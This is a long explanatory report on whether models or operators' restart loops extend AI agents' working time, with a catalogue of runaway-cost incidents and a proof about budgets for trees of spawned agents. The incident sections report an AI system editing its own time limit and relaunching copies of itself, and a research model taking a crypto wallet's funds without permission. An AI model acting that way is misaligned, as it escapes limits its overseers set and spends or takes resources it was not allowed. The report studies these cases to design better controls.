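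Lean's checking makes this result much more convincing than a program that passes most of its tests. But the agents had a lot of help with planning. They received the necessary definitions, 47 smaller results already proved in the September run, a one-sentence outline of the route to the theorem, and 59 intermediate statements to prove along the way. The lead only had to divide the work between these milestones. The scaffold also sent it 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue, so the run doesn't show whether the lead would have kept going without them.

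### How much the loop contributes

The loop and the model both contribute to these results, and a single success can't show how much is due to each. Carlini had given the same compiler project to earlier models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Restarting a model indefinitely therefore doesn't make up for what it can't do. Carlini may also have improved the scaffold between attempts, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

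The backlog calculation suggests why a modest improvement in the model can have a large effect. A model that breaks as much as it fixes makes no net progress over 2,000 sessions, while a slightly more careful one makes a little progress in each, which adds up. Lin saw that GPT-5.2 kept to long tasks better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. But Lin thought the wording of the prompts mattered more than either the model or the scaffold.

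Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, runs the same models with and without an outer loop, a comparison the large demonstrations lack. The loop repeatedly sends a coding agent through planning, coding and testing, and keeps the testing separate from the agent's own checks. Across three pairings of a model and a coding agent, three rounds of the loop raised scores by an average of 52%, which would take a score of 40 to about 61. Three rounds presumably use more computation than one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from how the loop organises the work.

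Carlini and Lin both describe setbacks, but neither gives a success rate for similar projects, and companies have a reason to publish their successes. People also chose goals that suited the method. C compilers have large test suites, Lean checks proofs automatically, and browsers have published standards, which Cursor put in the repository for the agents to consult. A long project without these checks, such as running a business, could go wrong for many sessions before anyone noticed.

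Without a control group, even a success may be weak evidence that the project needed so many agents. Shortly after Cursor's announcement, Willison (2026) reported that one engineer working with one agent had built a solid basic browser renderer in three days, using 20,000 lines of code. The engineer guided the agent throughout and was aiming for less than a full browser, so the two projects aren't directly comparable. But Willison had previously expected even a renderer like this to take millions of lines and an elaborate system of agents.

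## Who extends an agent's horizon in deployed systems

Carlini's script and Lin's planners kept coding agents working for weeks on goals that people had chosen. Both projects suggest that the people who build scaffolds and run agents do more to extend an agent's horizon than the model does. Evidence from ordinary use partly supports this, since people, and the timers and rules they set up, restart agents when they stop. But agents can now finish harder tasks mainly because the models have improved.

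### From AutoGPT to Ralph

Unattended loops are nearly as old as language-model agents. In the spring of 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT took a goal from the user, then repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next action and carried it out. The user had to approve each action unless they turned on "continuous mode". BabyAGI, released at about the same time, kept a task list. One model call did the top task, another added tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. Both programs could run indefinitely, but the models often repeated themselves or lost track, and few people completed long, useful projects with them. In 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley popularised "Ralph", a shell loop that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt file. Carlini's script is a loop of this kind.

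Ralph is simpler than BabyAGI but has produced much more, so a cleverer loop can't explain the improvement. By 2025, the models had become far better, and the coding agents inside the loop had gained good tools for editing files and running tests. The history alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### How current products restart agents

An *always-on agent* can act without waiting for a message from its user. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that build products on Claude, the agent is inactive most of the time. When, for example, another program sends a notification or a scheduled time arrives, the software adds the event to a list. A background program takes the event from the list and starts a run, in which the agent does the task and records what happened. The list prevents simultaneous events from starting competing runs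 and preserves events if something crashes.

Each run can be short because the background program provides continuity between runs, and a person does not have to send a message before each one. The user and the company behind the product still set the goal, but Anthropic describes these agents as "deciding how and when to act", which leaves the model some freedom.

Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in such agents mostly to the models. Newer models are better at judging when to check with the user, and they are cheaper. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, so the same budget pays for about 4.5 times as many solved tasks. Operators can now leave loops running that used to cost too much, and these longer runs are due partly to the model and partly to the operator.

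Coding products have changed in a similar way. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, reports that in August Cursor let its agents subscribe to events and resume work when one occurs. An agent automatically subscribes to every *pull request* it opens (a proposed change to a project's code that somebody can review before merging). If an automatic check fails, the agent restarts and fixes the problem without a new prompt. The agent therefore triggers its own later runs by opening a pull request, but only because Cursor wrote that rule. Cursor also added a `/goal` command that keeps an objective active until the agent meets it. Claude Code has a similar command, and when a goal is paused, it now checks in after 30 minutes even if the user hasn't come back.

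Builders also lift time limits because customers have longer jobs. Loomcycle, a platform for running agents, used to end scheduled runs after ten minutes. Gubsky (2026) explains in *Spawn, keep working, pick up the answer later* that this was too short for a nightly job that reads a quarter of a million rows. Loomcycle removed the cap in October. A Loomcycle agent can also start a *detached* subagent, which runs independently and never reports back. Before the October release, a detached subagent stuck in a loop would keep using tokens until an operator noticed. The release added an optional limit on the length of each run.

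| Feature | Who sets the goal | What starts the next run | Limit removed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Always-on agents | The user and the company behind the product | An event or a timer | A person's message before each run |
| Cursor's event subscriptions | The user | A change to a pull request, a chat message or a schedule | A new prompt after each result |
| Goal commands | The user | The product, until the agent meets the goal | The stop at the end of a reply |
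| Loomcycle's scheduled runs | Whoever writes the schedule | The scheduler | Ten minutes per run |
| Loomcycle's detached subagents | The parent agent, within its own task | The parent agent | The parent's wait for an answer |

The model starts the new agent only in the last row, and even there it uses an option that the platform's builder provided.

### One operator's five months

The developer Dan Holloran has run a larger arrangement at home since the summer. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a Mac mini that starts a Claude Code session five times a day to maintain eight software projects. Five runs a day for about 150 days comes to roughly 750 sessions, and each one goes as follows:

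1. A timer runs a script, which checks how much of the usage allowance remains and starts a lead agent with a long file of instructions.
2. The lead agent lists the available work in an order that Holloran fixed. Broken projects come before pull requests that fail their checks, followed by pull requests on which Holloran has commented and then by open requests for fixes and features. Last comes a scan for possible improvements.
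3. The lead agent gives each task to a subagent, which works on a fresh copy of the project.
4. A separate model reviews the change without seeing the subagent's reasoning. The subagent fixes the problems and asks for another review, until the reviewer replies "No issues found".
5. The subagent opens a pull request for Holloran.

Nothing becomes part of a project until Holloran merges it. The agents use their own account, which can open pull requests but not approve them. They ask for review only after every automatic check passes, and they put decisions that belong to Holloran in a file of numbered questions. Each pull request includes a list of the reviewer's findings that the subagent chose to skip, and Holloran reads that list first.

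The timer triggers every restart and Holloran set the priorities, so this case mostly supports the claim about operators. But the improvement scan turns ideas for follow-up work from earlier pull requests into new tasks, so the agents write part of the list that directs later sessions. They have also written 98 notes on past failures for later sessions to use, some of which correct earlier notes that were wrong. Over hundreds of sessions, the model could considerably influence a project's direction without ever restarting itself.

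The human review may also be less thorough than it sounds. In one November run, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. Four hours of continuous reviewing would have allowed about seven minutes for each. That run was unusually productive, and Holloran doesn't say what share of the agents' work overall was useful.

### How long agents run in practice

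Most sessions are nothing like Holloran's. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked after each message before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

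Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth. If better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each new release. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product itself also improved. On this view there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already work more independently than people let them.

The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks. People need time to find out what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement could still lengthen runs gradually. The user base was also growing quickly, which changes the mix of tasks. A better model may instead shorten runs by finishing the same job sooner, and subagents that work in parallel shorten them further.

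Other findings in the study do suggest that users extend the agent's horizon. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of exchanges compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced approving steps in advance with watching and stepping in. Claude often shortened its own runs. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

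The figures on running time cover only interactive sessions. Carlini's and Holloran's scripts start Claude Code in a non-interactive mode, so the data leave out loops like theirs, where operators do the most to extend a run. Anthropic also sells direct access to its models, but it can't reliably tell which of those requests belong to the same agent.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that measures the work of engineering teams, gives similar figures for its customers' use of Claude Code. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. Its chart shows a spike above 150 minutes soon after the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, then a return to about 90, which is within the range for the previous model. Jellyfish Research concludes that Opus 4.7 increased how long agents could run, but the spike looks more like people trying out a new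 model than a lasting change.

Running time also includes waiting, so a long run isn't necessarily a lot of work by the model. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automatic checks to finish. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another. The night lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of it, or about 3.8 hours. Much of the rest went on building and testing the app. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features, so an operator can get much more out of a night without changing the model.

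Data on what people ask for avoid this problem. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request made to OpenAI's Codex. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. Users chose the bigger jobs and the additional agents, but may have done so because the models had become good enough. The figures also include requests that Codex didn't complete.

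SoluTerminal, a small firm, has measured more directly what starts an agent's work. In *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (2026), it reports that in one week in November, 57% of its spending on Claude went on work that began with a message from another agent, and about 20% went on work that a person started. One firm isn't a representative sample, and this one runs an unusual number of agents, but in such a system most of the immediate triggers can come from models even though people set it up.

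### Longer tasks in the same loop

The best evidence for the models' contribution comes from METR, the evaluation organisation whose data Ord and Zhao analysed. METR defines an agent's *time horizon* as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

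METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The definition excludes much of what operators add by running many agents. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

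METR always tests a model inside a scaffold, so better scaffolds could explain some of the growth. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent practical improvement came from Claude Code and Codex. It also complains that METR doesn't test models inside these tools, but METR had tested both, as it pointed out in a comment on the essay.

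METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its horizon in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which has some calls propose actions and others rate them before it carries out the best. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researcher repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Codex did worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

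Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimate, so too small a budget doesn't seem to explain its result. But both products were designed for work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Both models are also more than a year old, and today's products might do better.

In this test, an elaborate scaffold added little over a simple one for these two models. But every arrangement had a loop. Even ReAct gives the model tools and lets it make repeated calls, which a long task could hardly do without, so the comparison doesn't show what the models could have done in a single call.

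Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different result with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of test results for 18 models in several scaffolds. After adjusting for cost and test difficulty, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost.

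The two findings are compatible because METR measures how hard a task an agent can finish with a generous budget, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how well it scores for a given cost. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that most of their scaffolds were specialised for one test and may not work as well elsewhere. A scaffold that reduces costs can still extend a system's horizon indirectly by letting the operator pay for many more runs.

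### Work that moves from the scaffold into the model

Some builders are removing parts of their scaffolds, as would be expected if models are taking over work that scaffolds used to do. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised companies to fold many of their subagents into one main loop. Companies had often built separate components to classify a request, plan the steps and handle each subject. In comparisons at several of them, a single agent that loads instructions on demand often gave better results than a team of subagents, and often at lower cost. According to Anthropic, reviewers of such designs often conclude that the model can now manage without most of the extra components. One unnamed customer measured roughly twice the speed, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the advice.

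Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context reduces performance or when tasks can run in parallel. The comparisons were more about the quality and cost of business agents than the length of their work. Anthropic also sells the models, so it benefits when customers rely more on them and less on other software.

A longer project at the software company Asana suggests the same. Moore reports that up to four coding agents rewrote a large set of tests in two weeks, which the company had expected to take a staffed team at least five years. Asana first tried a more structured scaffold, but a five-sentence prompt worked better. An engineer checked on the agents twice a day and reviewed every change.

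In these cases the model took over planning and dividing the work, but a timer, a rule or a person still has to start the next run. A better model can both simplify the scaffold and make the operator's loop more productive, as happened when Carlini moved the same compiler project from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's records of its own research show how hard it is to separate these effects in daily use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models probably account for much of the increase, but the tools could also have improved in that time, and the researchers could have become better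 at choosing what to delegate.

### Starting helpers with and without an invitation

Even when a model starts other agents, its reasons may be ordinary. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude delegates when a task matches the description of an available subagent. Suppose an operator describes a subagent as "use for searching the code", and Claude starts it to search the code. Claude made the choice, but the operator invited it, so this isn't evidence that Claude wants to outlast its session. Most messages between SoluTerminal's agents are presumably of this kind.

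It would be different if nobody had provided for helpers and the agent started one anyway, for example by writing a script that calls a model from the command line. It would be more serious still if the agent had been told not to do this, or if it set the script to keep running after the task was over. Even then, the agent might only be trying to finish the user's job. A researcher could learn more about its aims by giving it the same task with helpers available, unmentioned or forbidden, and by including some tasks where a helper would be useless.

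These cases look the same in a log that records only "agent A started agent B". To distinguish them, the log also has to include the tools, tool descriptions and instructions that agent A had at the time.

### Why operators remove the pauses

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gave reasons to expect operators to extend their systems. Branwen argued that agents would win out over tools that only answer questions and leave every action to a person, a design some people had hoped would be safer. The essay's two reasons are that an agent is worth more to its owner because it doesn't have to wait for a slow human, and that it can become more capable by choosing what to look up, compute and learn from.

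The argument about speed also applies to restarts. If an agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 50 for someone to notice that it has stopped, it works four hours a day. A script that restarts it immediately lets the same model work 24 hours a day, six times as long. An operator whose competitors use such a script has a strong reason to use one too.

Despite this incentive, people still check some of what agents do. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, with a lower share for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Holloran and Asana's engineer stopped supervising individual steps but still reviewed each change before accepting it. Reviewing a finished change takes much less time than supervising every step, and it still catches some serious mistakes. People may not keep reviewing, though, as the volume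 of changes grows.

If operators supply the restarts, training a model to stop early limits the length of each session but not the number of sessions. If a developer trained a model to stop work after an hour, Carlini's script would still start a new session whatever the last one produced, giving the model another hour each time. MONA has the same limitation, because it shapes the choices a model makes within an episode and doesn't restrict how many episodes an operator runs.

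Some trained behaviour carries over between sessions because they all use the same model. A model that refuses to work towards a harmful goal will tend to refuse again after each restart, although over enough attempts it is likely to comply occasionally. A model can also learn not to leave processes running, and to report work that looks like part of something it shouldn't help with. But it can judge only from what a session contains, and an operator can divide a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless. A limit on total duration has to be set in the scheduler, the operator's account or somewhere else where someone can see all the sessions together.

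### Data that would settle the shares

Evaluators usually keep the scaffold fixed and change the model. To divide the credit, they would have to vary both on the same tasks, with the same total budget. Suppose such a test gave these time horizons (the numbers are invented):

| | One session | Restart loop with notes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Older model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Newer model | 8 hours | 24 hours |

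The newer model lengthens the horizon 8 times without the loop and 12 times with it. The loop doubles the older model's horizon and triples the newer one's. Together they give a factor of 24, and because the effects multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over the two orders in which someone could make the changes, the model's share is

$$\frac{\tfrac12(\ln 8 + \ln 12)}{\ln 24} \approx 72\%,$$

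and the loop's is 28%. Real shares would depend on the tasks and on which models and loops the researchers compared. METR's scaffold test would fill in only part of such a table, because both of its columns would contain loops.

An experiment of this kind measures ability, but it would not show who extends agents in daily use. To find that out, operators or vendors would need to record what started each run (a person, a timer, an event or another agent) and who or what wrote the goal. They would also need to separate the model's working time from waiting, as Blahunka did, and link sessions that belong to one project. SoluTerminal's count covers what started each run, for one firm in one week. A vendor could also switch off automatic restarts for a random sample of willing customers, then compare how much long work they still completed.

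## Reports of runaway loops and spawned agents

Vendors seldom publish records of what started each run, so most public evidence about agents that kept going too long comes from users who complained about the cost. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) contains the largest collection of these complaints, with 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026, and counts 63 of them as confirmed budget overruns.

### How Khan chose and labelled the cases

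Khan searched bug reports from 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and users report bugs, for terms like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks, and either a setting that limits cost or tokens or a bug report with an overrun in its title. Khan catalogued a report if it gave a loss in money or a jump in token use, described a specific way the system had failed, or led the project's maintainers to acknowledge the problem.

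Khan divides the 110 entries as follows:

- 63 confirmed overruns, in which a user reported excess costs with symptoms that others could reproduce
- 28 gaps, in which a maintainer acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken
- 14 requests for a budget feature, without a report of an overrun
- 5 borderline cases

To test the labelling, a second person labelled the entries without seeing Khan's choices. The two raters used four labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and maintainer's statement) and agreed 89.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Given how common each label was, two people labelling at random would agree about 35% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

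$$\kappa = \frac{0.894 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} \approx 0.84.$$

Khan's exact figure for agreement is 0.837, which is high. But the four labels in this test differ from the four types in the list above. The catalogue has 82 entries labelled as bugs, fixed or unfixed, and only 63 confirmed overruns. Khan calls the division into types a coarser editorial grouping, so the agreement supports the count of 63 only indirectly.

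The raters agreed much less on what caused each problem (kappa of 0.44), so the group sizes below are approximate.

| Main cause | Entries | Projects |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Retry loops, in which a system keeps repeating a step | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 | 7 |
| No budget feature at all | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out, in which several agents spend at once | 11 | 6 |
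| Storage, images, or settings that the software silently dropped | 25 | not combined |

A budget that would work for one agent can fail when several helpers spend from it at once. Suppose $1 remains and five helpers each check the balance before making an 80-cent call. If they all check before any of them pays, all five calls go ahead and the total is $4. Khan also tests a kind of budget designed to prevent this.

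Only 11 of the 110 entries mainly involve delegation. Most of these overruns happened without agents starting other agents, and some happened without a loop. In one project, for example, a model that kept notes on an agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single call.

### Recurrence and frequency

In two entries, Claude Code got into a loop while compacting a conversation, the step that is supposed to keep a long episode going. One user spent $235 in four days. Developers fixed that bug two days after the report, but the thread about the second entry refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a user of another project.

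The same kinds of fault recur in projects that different teams built. The catalogue can't show how often they occur, because Khan selected projects and reports partly for signs of overruns and has no count of the runs that went well. The 63 overruns would amount to about one in 1,600 runs if there were 100,000 runs in total, but one in 1.6 million if there were 100 million. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor, and companies may record their incidents only in private.

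Khan checked a second sample, the 20 most-starred projects from a search for "LLM agent", whether or not they showed signs of cost problems. Twelve had at least one report that seemed to qualify, so the pattern is less likely to come only from how Khan chose the first sample. But popular projects get so many bug reports that finding one overrun isn't surprising. Only one person labelled this sample, using just the title and first comment for most reports.

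The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025. Khan doesn't infer a trend from this, because the number of agent projects also grew. Khan also found no case in which a safeguard stopped an overrun before any user had paid for it, but people rarely report charges they avoided.

Users can also misread an agent's task list. In *CLI*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, someone using an August 2026 version complained that GPT-5.6 Sol started large numbers of tasks that never finished. A reply explained that the subagents had most likely run and finished normally, and that the extra lines in the task list were placeholders left over from requests the software had interrupted or retried. Counting the lines in that list would therefore overstate the number of agents spawned.

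### A corrupted record and a $50,000 bill

A more expensive case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives the details. An unnamed financial company had an agent that resolved discrepancies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

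That comes to roughly $3.30 per request and more than four requests per second. Nobody had attacked or tricked the agent, and a cap of 200 requests would have stopped it after it had spent less than $700.

A spending alert might not have helped. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service records an action in its activity log within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. An agent that spends $50,000 in an hour will have finished long before an alert based on that data goes out.

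The agent was still working on the task the company had given it, but it mistakenly kept retrying after a failure it couldn't fix. The company had set no effective limit on requests or spending, which made the mistake expensive, and had let the agent change live records, which made it more harmful. Churchill recommends that the software check a limit before each paid action, and that the agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. Churchill's firm runs its own agents and took the facts from published reports, so its account adds detail but isn't independent confirmation.

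### An agent that rented servers to scan a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent that tried to join in May. The agent said its user wanted an index of the network. It asked the administrators to create its registration files, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

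The agent later submitted a pull request and set up rented servers on Amazon Web Services. Participants misled it for fun and tried to catch it in "tarpits", traps meant to waste a language model's time. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. Some of the participants' tricks may have increased the bill.

At first the agent respected the restriction on writing code that it had been careful to mention. It seems to have had no comparable restriction on spending. The operator had given it an Amazon key that would expire the following week, which limited how long it could spend money but not how much. A cap on tokens wouldn't have limited the bill either, because a rented server costs money for as long as it runs, even if the agent makes no more calls.

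The job also had no natural end. DN42 takes its IPv6 addresses from a private block of $2^{120}$ addresses. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years. Any practical scan can cover only a tiny selection, so someone has to decide when that selection is large enough.

The agent was pursuing its task. The operator had asked for the index and supplied the key, and the agent set up the servers. A hard spending limit on the Amazon account would have applied to both the agent and everything it rented.

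### The AI Scientist's relaunching script

An older and much-cited case comes from the 2024 paper on The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The system used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, edit and run their code, and write up the results as papers. Its developers reported that in one run it wrote experiment code that launched new copies of itself, and the number of running processes kept growing until a person stepped in.

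Each copy could start another without calling the model, so containing the script required limiting the number of processes, not calls or tokens. The developers reported no evidence that the model was trying to make more copies, and a bug is the more likely explanation.

Sometimes the system's experiments ran longer than the developers allowed. The system then tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. This looks more purposeful than the relaunching script, because the edit was a way to get the experiment finished. There was a limit this time, but the system treated it as more code to change. A time limit is safer in a separate program that the agent can't edit.

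The developers recommended running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and limited storage. The second version, released in 2025, could work with less human-written starting code, but it still came with a warning that code written by the model might start unintended processes and advice to run it in a sandbox. The episode is good evidence that generated programs can escape a limit on the model that wrote them, but the models involved are now far out of date, and the paper did not report how often this happened.

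### Repetition and the pursuit of an aim

By contrast, a case reported in October involved purposeful action without any reported loop. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that OpenAI had asked to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed tokens to pay the fees for testing the app on a practice network. When it failed to get free ones, it used a wallet that already held some, without permission. The tokens had little real value. The model found another way to reach its goal after meeting an obstacle, which the accounting agent apparently never did in its 15,000 requests.

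| Case | Error or pursuit of the task | Who started or allowed it | Limit that was missing or in the wrong place |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's compaction loop | Error, probably in the product | The product's code | Total cost of the episode |
| Accounting agent | An error during the task | The model retried; the company gave it free rein | Number and cost of requests |
| DN42 scan | Pursuit of the task | The operator asked for the scan; the agent set up servers | Spending on the cloud account |
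| Relaunching script | Probably an error | The model wrote it; the developers ran it with little isolation | Number of processes |
| Edits to the time limit | Pursuit of the task | The model | A time limit beyond the model's reach |
| Crypto wallet | Pursuit of the task | The model | Access to the wallet |

A runaway loop is not evidence of a long-term aim, because a program with a faulty stopping condition can repeat one action indefinitely without representing any future result. An ordinary script does this when it keeps sending requests to a server that is down. The run lasts until someone stops it or the money runs out, so its length doesn't show how far ahead the model was planning.

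Changing the situation would help show whether an agent is stuck in a faulty loop, trying to keep running, or pursuing a result. One change is to remove the error. If the accounting agent's formatting tool had accepted the empty value, the agent would presumably have corrected the record and moved on, whereas an agent that wanted to keep running would have looked for another reason to continue. Another change is to block the agent's current method. An agent in a faulty loop will repeat the blocked action, while one pursuing a result will try something else, as OpenAI's model did with the wallet.

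But resourcefulness of that kind shows only that the agent was pursuing some result, which may be as short-term as passing a test. To detect a longer aim, researchers would have to let the agent finish the task and see what it leaves running. One forgotten helper would be weak evidence; the evidence would be stronger if the agent, unasked, kept setting up helpers with the same goal and restored them after someone removed them. None of the cases here includes observations like that.

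A catalogue of cost overruns is also a poor place to look for long-term aims, because it includes only those expensive enough for somebody to notice. An agent that scheduled one short call a month to pursue a goal of its own might cost a few cents a year, and no user would report a charge that small.

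## Counting resources across spawned agents and programs

A cap on one agent's tokens would have missed both the servers that the DN42 agent rented and The AI Scientist's relaunching script. A whole-tree budget, which covers an agent and everything it starts, can catch such cases if it counts the right resources and attributes each use to the right agents.

### What to count and whom to charge

An agent can use a great deal of one resource while hardly touching the others, so the budget needs a separate figure for each.

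| Resource | What a cap on it stops | How use adds up across the tree |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tokens | Long reasoning and repeated rereading | Sum over all agents |
| Calls to models and tools | Retry loops | Sum over all agents |
| Money | Paid services such as rented servers | Sum, including charges still to come |
| Elapsed time | Anything that keeps running | Helpers working side by side share the same hour |
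| Processor time | Generated programs that never call a model | Sum over all processes |
| Agents and processes | Fan-out | Number running at once, and number ever started |

Unlike the other resources, elapsed time doesn't sum across helpers. The simplest way to limit it is a deadline that every helper inherits.

Each use of a resource has to count against the agent responsible and all its ancestors. Suppose a lead agent starts a planner, the planner starts a coder, and the coder runs a script that takes 12 seconds of processor time. All three agents' totals should rise by 12 seconds. If only the coder's total rose, the planner could start a new coder with a fresh allowance whenever the old one ran out.

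### The conservation rule

A parent can also divide its allowance among its children in advance. This is safe if an agent's own use plus the allowances it gives its children never exceeds its own allowance:

$$c_A + \sum_i B_i \le B_A.$$

Here $B_A$ is the agent's allowance, $c_A$ is the amount it uses itself, and the $B_i$ are its children's allowances. An agent that starts with 1,000,000 tokens, uses 100,000 and gives its two children 400,000 and 300,000 has 200,000 left. The rule applies to each resource separately.

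Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove that the rule keeps the whole tree within the root's budget. Let $T_A$ be the total use of agent $A$ and everything below it. The proof works upward from the lowest agents:

1. An agent without children uses only its own share, so $T_A = c_A$. The scaffold stops it at its allowance, so $T_A \le B_A$.
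2. Now take an agent whose children have all stayed within their allowances, so that $T_i \le B_i$ for each child. Then

$$T_A = c_A + \sum_i T_i \le c_A + \sum_i B_i \le B_A.$$

3. Repeating step 2 one level at a time eventually reaches the root, whose total is therefore within its budget.

Retries don't change the result as long as they draw on the same allowance.

An agent's own use and the allowances it gives its children must together stay within its allowance. If the rule limited only the sum of the children's allowances to the parent's allowance, a root with a million tokens could spend them all, and each level below could spend another million. A tree with three levels below the root could then use four million tokens. The proof in the paper's appendix starts from this weaker rule and switches to the stronger one because the weaker one isn't enough. In the paper's example, an orchestrator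 has 30 iterations and 100 tool calls, and its three helpers' allowances add up to exactly 30 and 100. This satisfies the stronger rule only if the orchestrator uses no iterations or tool calls itself.

Talluri and colleagues state three assumptions:

- Every tool call has a fixed cost in each resource.
- Every search of the code ends within a fixed depth, so that every agent's run is finite.
- At each step, an agent chooses among finitely many actions.

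The induction relies most heavily on the premise that no agent ever exceeds its own allowance. Talluri and colleagues leave this to a tracker, but the tracker only checks before each iteration whether the agent has already reached a limit. An agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens would pass the check and could then make a call that uses 6,000. To prevent this, the tracker would have to check that the remaining allowance covers the most the next call could use.

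Model calls don't have fixed costs anyway. If the costs are random, the rule holds only for expected use, and Talluri and colleagues bound the chance of exceeding the allowance by $t$ tokens at

$$e^{-2t^2/(nM^2)}$$

for a run of $n$ steps that use at most $M$ tokens each. With their figures of 50 steps and 6,000 tokens, the chance of an overrun of 100,000 tokens is at most about one in 67,000. For an overrun of 10,000 tokens, however, the bound is 89%, which is hardly a guarantee.

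The system can check the rule before it calls any model by going through the planned tree once. This works only when the plan fixes which agents will run and how much each will need for itself. If an agent decides partway through to start a helper, the scaffold has to check the rule again then. Frequent checks take little time, since Talluri and colleagues measured 0.65 microseconds for each.

### When several agents spend at once

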